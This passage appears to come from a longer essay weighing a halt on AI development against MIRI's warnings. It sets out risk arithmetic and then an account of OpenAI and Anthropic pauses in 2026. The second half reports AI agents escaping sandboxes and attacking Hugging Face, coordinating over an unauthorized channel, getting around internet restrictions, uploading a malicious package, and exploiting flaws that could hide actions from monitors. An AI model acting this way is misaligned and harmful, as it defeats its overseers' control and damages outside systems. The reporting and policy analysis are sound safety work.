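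A halt does much better. In the example, even a halt that holds perfectly leaves a 15% risk, for instance from a secret project or from whatever people build when it ends. Governments might not keep to it, but a halt with a 50% chance of failing still cuts the risk by 9.5 percentage points. Someone who objects that a halt "probably won't work" needs to say what would happen if it failed. If failure only returns the world to its present course, a halt can be worth trying even when it is likely to fail.

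A failed halt might leave things worse than before, as Forethought warns about Plan A's growing stock of chips. If *c* is the risk after a collapse, the halt is the better choice as long as:

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × *c* < 34%

This is true for any *c* below 53%. If a collapse raised the risk to 60%, the halt would need at least a 58% chance of holding to be worth trying.

#### Stopping alone

When one developer stops alone, a rival builds much the same system on much the same schedule, and the risk stays at 34%. Geuss imagines the directors of the oil company BP in a similar predicament. If a critic wants them to waste and pollute less, they could answer that changing the company's policies would bankrupt it, that Shell and others would take its place, and that nothing would improve. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence about how AI companies behave. Geuss also doesn't think it shows that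 the critic is wrong. It may show that the problem is in the market where all the companies compete, so that replacing one company's directors would achieve little.

The result also depends on treating the danger as a single event, the same whoever builds first. Suppose instead that two developers each build a system that could cause a catastrophe, that a jump happens to both or to neither, and that luck otherwise affects each one separately. The total risk is then:

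0.3 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9²) = 43%

If one of them stops, the risk falls to 34%. So stopping alone can help when every extra project adds danger, or when the developer that stops is more careless than its rivals. It makes things worse if that developer is the most careful and would otherwise have got there first. The time gained would probably be short, because a single American company usually has rivals closer behind it than the Chinese one, which Scher and colleagues placed about six months behind.

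A developer that can't usefully stop alone can still help bring about an agreement. In the example, a halt with an even chance of holding lowers the risk by 9.5 points. If a company's public support made governments 10 percentage points more likely to try a halt, that support would by itself lower the risk by about one point. The company could also offer to stop if its rivals did. Neither step requires MIRI to have an alignment method.

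### Planning only for gradual progress

Some researchers, like Rohin Shah, leave a sudden jump in capabilities out of their work because they think it unlikely, which is a better reason than MIRI having no answer to it. Leaving it out can make sense even for someone who thinks a jump fairly likely, if research can do little about it.

In the invented example, a developer can afford only one of two safety projects. One would cut the risk from 10% to 5% if capabilities don't jump. The other tackles the harder problem and would cut the risk from 90% to 88% if they do.

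| Safety work | Risk with a jump | Risk without a jump | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 90% | 10% | 34% |
| Project for gradual progress | 90% | 5% | 30.5% |
| Project for a jump | 88% | 10% | 33.4% |

The project for gradual progress is worth 3.5 points and the project for a jump 0.6, although a jump accounts for 27 of the 34 points of risk. On these figures, the project for a jump would be worth more only if the chance of a jump were above about 71%. So the developer should fund the gradual-progress project first. It might still want to spend something on the jump, because early research on a neglected problem could turn out to be worth more than two points. Developers who say they work where they can make progress are being reasonable.

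But a developer that then forgets about the jump will believe it has brought the risk down to 5%, when by its own estimates the risk is 30.5%. If its directors had agreed to build at any risk below 10%, they would approve a system they should have refused. So the developer can't justify building the system with the same reasoning that justified the research budget.

Under the sure-thing principle in decision theory, people choosing between two options can ignore any circumstance in which both lead to the same result. Someone choosing between two umbrellas, for example, can ignore the chance of a dry day. After a jump, the two safety projects leave nearly the same risk, 90% and 88%, so the jump hardly affects the choice between them, but it greatly affects the choice between building and a halt, because a halt that holds probably prevents the jump.

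#### Yudkowsky's warning and a reply to it

In April 2022, Yudkowsky warned against piling up convenient assumptions. He allowed that someone might have a sound argument for staking everything on a single unlikely assumption, but said they could do that only once. A developer who doesn't keep count might assume that progress will be gradual, then that its tests will catch a deceptive model, and then that its rivals will leave time for repairs, each of which sounds fair on its own.

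Yudkowsky also thought that schemes resting on such assumptions usually do harm, because they draw money and effort away from people who are dealing with the situation as it is. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because some people kept facing the facts and were ready when something unexpectedly went well.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to that post, makes the strongest case for planning around a hopeful possibility. The title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still rescue a losing player. Good players who are far behind work out which cards could save them, rather than trying to lose by less. They then play as though one of those cards is coming, while knowing that it probably isn't.

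The writer agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody should bet on something unlikely because it is comfortable to believe, but distinguishes this from working on something that must go right for people to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go well, and someone can reasonably work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. An alignment researcher who assumes gradual progress may be doing that.

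Readers of the response pointed out that a Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. One reader added that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem, so even a few people with bad plans could outweigh many with good ones. The writer accepted the concern but thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans.

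The reply to Yudkowsky succeeds for research. Studying how to align models that improve gradually takes money and time, but leaves most other possibilities open. The reply is less convincing for building a system that could set off a jump, because a mistake would leave no chance to try anything else. MIRI's own history shows how easily people can overlook a possible way to succeed. In 2022 its leaders had written off global coordination, and by 2024 they thought it was the best chance left. If a developer had built a superintelligence in 2023 because no alternative seemed possible, nobody would have had the chance to find out whether that judgment was mistaken.

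### What the answer depends on

The example favors a halt, but other plausible numbers would reverse it. The next table changes one input at a time. The halt has a 50% chance of holding except in rows that change that chance.

| Change to the example | Risk from building | Risk from trying a halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 24.5% |
| The chance of a jump is 20% | 26% | 20.5% |
| The chance of a jump is 5% | 14% | 14.5% |
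| The present plan fails 60% of the time after a jump | 25% | 20% |
| A halt that holds still leaves a 30% risk | 34% | 32% |
| A halt has only a 10% chance of holding | 34% | 32.1% |
| A collapsed halt raises the risk to 60% | 34% | 37.5% |

The chance of a jump matters most to the argument between MIRI and the developers. At 5%, building is slightly safer than trying a halt, so this example gives a developer who sincerely thinks the chance is that low no reason to support a halt. At 20%, roughly the probability that Richard Ngo gave Soares's view in 2022, a halt is clearly better. The 5% row slightly overstates the risk under a halt, because it keeps that risk at 15% even though the lower chance of a jump should reduce it too.

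MIRI's failure to find an alignment method is mainly a reason not to switch to MIRI's research. It doesn't change the chance of a sudden jump in capabilities, or the chance that the developer's plan would survive one. It may be weak evidence that a halt would help less, since people would have to use the time to find a method, and MIRI's years of work suggest that this will be slow.

The overall level of danger doesn't settle the matter either, because the choice depends on how much each option would change the risk. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that AI development should stop if alignment is very hard, and that the focus should be on research if it is easier. A commenter answered that the absolute probability of doom is only one factor among many. Someone who puts the risk from building at 80% should still reject a halt with an even chance of holding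 if the risk would be 70% if it held and 95% if it collapsed, since the average is 82.5%. Someone who puts the risk from building at only 10% should prefer a halt with the same odds if it would cut the risk to 2% if it held and leave it at 10% if it didn't, since the average is 6%.

The example also counts only the risk of catastrophe. A halt would delay new medicines and other benefits, and would give governments powers they might abuse. A government willing to accept five extra points of risk to avoid these harms would still choose the original halt, which lowers the risk by 9.5 points, but not one that lowered it by only two. The best reason to turn down MIRI's proposal would be that these harms outweigh the reduction in risk, and a government could give that reason without mentioning MIRI's research record.

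## What have developers done when their own safeguards fell short?

The reply assumes that a developer needs a better alternative before it can act on a warning. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work on their most capable models, more than once, and neither had a new alignment method to switch to. They used the time for repairs. The pauses were short, though, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

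### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a rule requiring stricter safeguards as its models gained dangerous capabilities. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models, which Anthropic (2026) describes as originally a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, working out levels 2 and 3 in detail but leaving level 4 and above largely undefined because models that capable were still several generations away.

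Anthropic originally committed to pausing training if its safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, also call this a commitment to pause. The commitment didn't depend on anyone having another way to build the model.

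Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company now keeps a list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the higher levels by itself. For example,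 a RAND report says that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

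These are mostly arguments against stopping alone, which is different from having no better method. But the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold supports part of MIRI's charge. If a company can't tell after months of testing whether a model has crossed one threshold, it would have a much harder time with a model that crossed several in a single training run.

Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued about whether the early commitments had ever implied that a developer would pause even if others did not. One quoted a text saying that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read this as "unless others aren't delaying". The same text warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce universally.

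Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Commenters on the post's LessWrong copy discussed a remark, apparently by Yudkowsky, that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. They disagreed about how reliably anyone could remember what he had thought of the policy earlier.

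### The pauses of 2026

Later that year both companies stopped or delayed some of their work anyway.

| Announced or reported (2026) | What the company held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run |
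| August 31 | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Claude models had reached real systems during tests | Several weeks |
| September 25 | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around limits on its internet access | Until October 1 |
| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Postponed; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |
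| November 30 | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks, to January |

#### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. Its persistence let it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Existing tests hadn't caught these failures, so OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests.

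In the more serious case, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by METR, described in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists two triggers for slowing down, this attack and early evidence that Astra, a different model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also mentioned rapid progress in its internal research.

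Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed this work case by case to decide what could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for certain results, on its latest models intended for release.

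OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it ran smaller experiments to collect evidence that the models were aligned. Meanwhile, it separated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from one another, and expanded its automatic monitoring. If an alert looked serious and staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

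According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experiments. It also reported a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models very hard hacking tasks and tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed a fault it knew about, but much weaker evidence about faults that nobody had seen.

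#### The September pause

On September 20, about three weeks after the restart, an agent in another training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. When its ordinary tools failed during a search task, the agent found an indirect route to an outside chatbot and sent it questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

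OpenAI's monitoring mostly worked. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Qianlong, says that the alarm went off within 15 minutes and reviewers responded three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own defenses). ChatGPT and the company's public services kept running.

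OpenAI permanently abandoned the affected run. It noted that the reward signal had already correctly penalized what the agent did. The agent did it anyway, which shows why a developer can't infer good behavior from a good reward signal. The incident doesn't show that alignment fails when abilities jump, since abilities hadn't jumped.

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the training pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, they had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI itself linked the pause to the September 20 incident.

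OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on October 1. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it first had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened its network. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The 11 days in the headline start on September 20, but OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, so that pause may have been shorter.

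On October 22 the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

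#### The release OpenAI withheld

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse than Astra in safety tests. According to Exame, OpenAI said in November that it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

Withholding a model's release protects the public from its misuse, but its developer can still use it. The same article describes Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' discussions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and also harder to control, and that some might never be released. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risks. If capability jumped suddenly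 during training, the danger would begin well before any decision about release.

#### Anthropic's pauses

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But by the end of the month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

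The Qianlong report presents the freeze as a response to three incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Outside evaluators had misconfigured their networks, and Claude models had reached real servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

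The November delay is the exception to the pattern, because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 30 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it could then provide, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January. Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, the delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

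Anthropic judged its own alignment work not good enough and postponed the run, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers can't act without a replacement plan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

### Did the companies act because they knew what to fix?

None of the companies cited MIRI's argument as a reason for these steps, and none of the steps was a response to a sudden capability generalization. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability, which rose from the "High" level in February to "Critical" by September 1. The rise was fast but happened over several releases.

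A defender of the reply could therefore argue that these episodes are irrelevant. An agent escaped, engineers found and fixed the flaw that let it out, and training continued. MIRI's warning gives developers no specific flaw to fix, so a developer who paused because of it wouldn't know what to do during the pause or when to end it.

Pausing over a known fault is different from pausing over a possible jump in capability, but the difference is smaller than it looks. OpenAI cut off access to the long-running model before it had tests for the new failures. In September, its own agents found flaws during the pause that nobody had known about when it began. Anthropic's November delay didn't begin with a fault. Each time, the companies had some standard for starting again, even if it was only their own satisfaction. A pause over a possible jump would need one too, and MIRI and its critics have been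 unable to agree on any.

The pauses also depended on developers being able to see the problem and survive it. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, and OpenAI learned from it. After a sharp left turn, developers might not get the chance to learn. Nothing that happened in 2026 tested whether a developer would stop before such an event because of an argument alone. The closest case is Anthropic's November delay, which was not prompted by a specific incident but followed a year with many of them.

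### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 a letter from employees, "Pacing the Frontier", called for slower development. Dario Amodei took up the phrase in his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) lists his three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. In October Anthropic agreed to have METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

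Amodei's second essay, on November 30, proposed principles for American law. Companies would have to report serious incidents and assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block a release. He also wanted to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before anyone could use a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, and safety research is exempt.

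A waiting period does more the faster the AI is. Suppose the next model would take *N* days of research at the old speed, and the new model makes research *s* times as fast. After a wait of *w* days:

time to the next model = *w* + (*N* − *w*) / *s*

With an invented *N* of 180 days, the results are:

| Waiting period | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
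|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

Anthropic's rule delays the company by about a week if the speed only doubles. If a new model turned out to be far better at research, the rule would still guarantee people two weeks to study it before it worked on its successor. The rule would do nothing about a jump during training, because the wait starts only when training ends.

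Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on November 22. As Exame reports, he proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling for capability and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. One way to measure capability would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

perplexity = e^loss

Here the loss is the model's average prediction error. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2 means a model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but says he doesn't know what they would be.

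This is an unusually direct acknowledgment from a developer's chief scientist that abilities might appear without warning. He wants a ceiling, but his range is an extrapolation. A ceiling on perplexity alone would also miss gains that come after pretraining, such as Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 from a better harness. Companies also use different data, so their figures aren't comparable. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

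On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

MIRI wants a halt, and by its standard all of these proposals are too weak. Amodei's law would let companies keep training larger models if they waited, tested and reported. Pachocki's ceiling comes closer to a halt, since developers would have to meet agreed safety targets before going past it. But the ceiling is meant to rise, so it resembles Plan A more than MIRI's treaty. Altman and Brockman propose limits but assume that somebody will build superintelligence.

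Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Amodei's "race to the top" strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under this strategy, Anthropic stays at the frontier and its good practices push rivals to improve. He objects that this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he thinks the practices at "the top" are still far from adequate.

### The case against slowing

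In September, soon after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, President Trump told reporters that the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes". He said the people asking for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Leading China is a reason not to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement that binds both countries. The argument also assumes that winning is worth something, which MIRI denies.

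Others distrust the people who would slow or halt AI development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays the view of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier companies to favor existing ones, because they can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could also abuse the powers their own draft would grant.

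Rivals also kept developing their models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Google releases its next model while Anthropic delays its own, the delay may reduce the danger from Anthropic without reducing the total danger by much.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, doubts that outsiders can know the November delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. On October 26, five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure, the company had told investors about a delay of more than a month in the papers for its stock market listing. The post accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in such papers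 carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on schedule ten days before the listing.

A reader of the LessWrong post about the delay thought the delay was more than a gesture, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 other employees were following.
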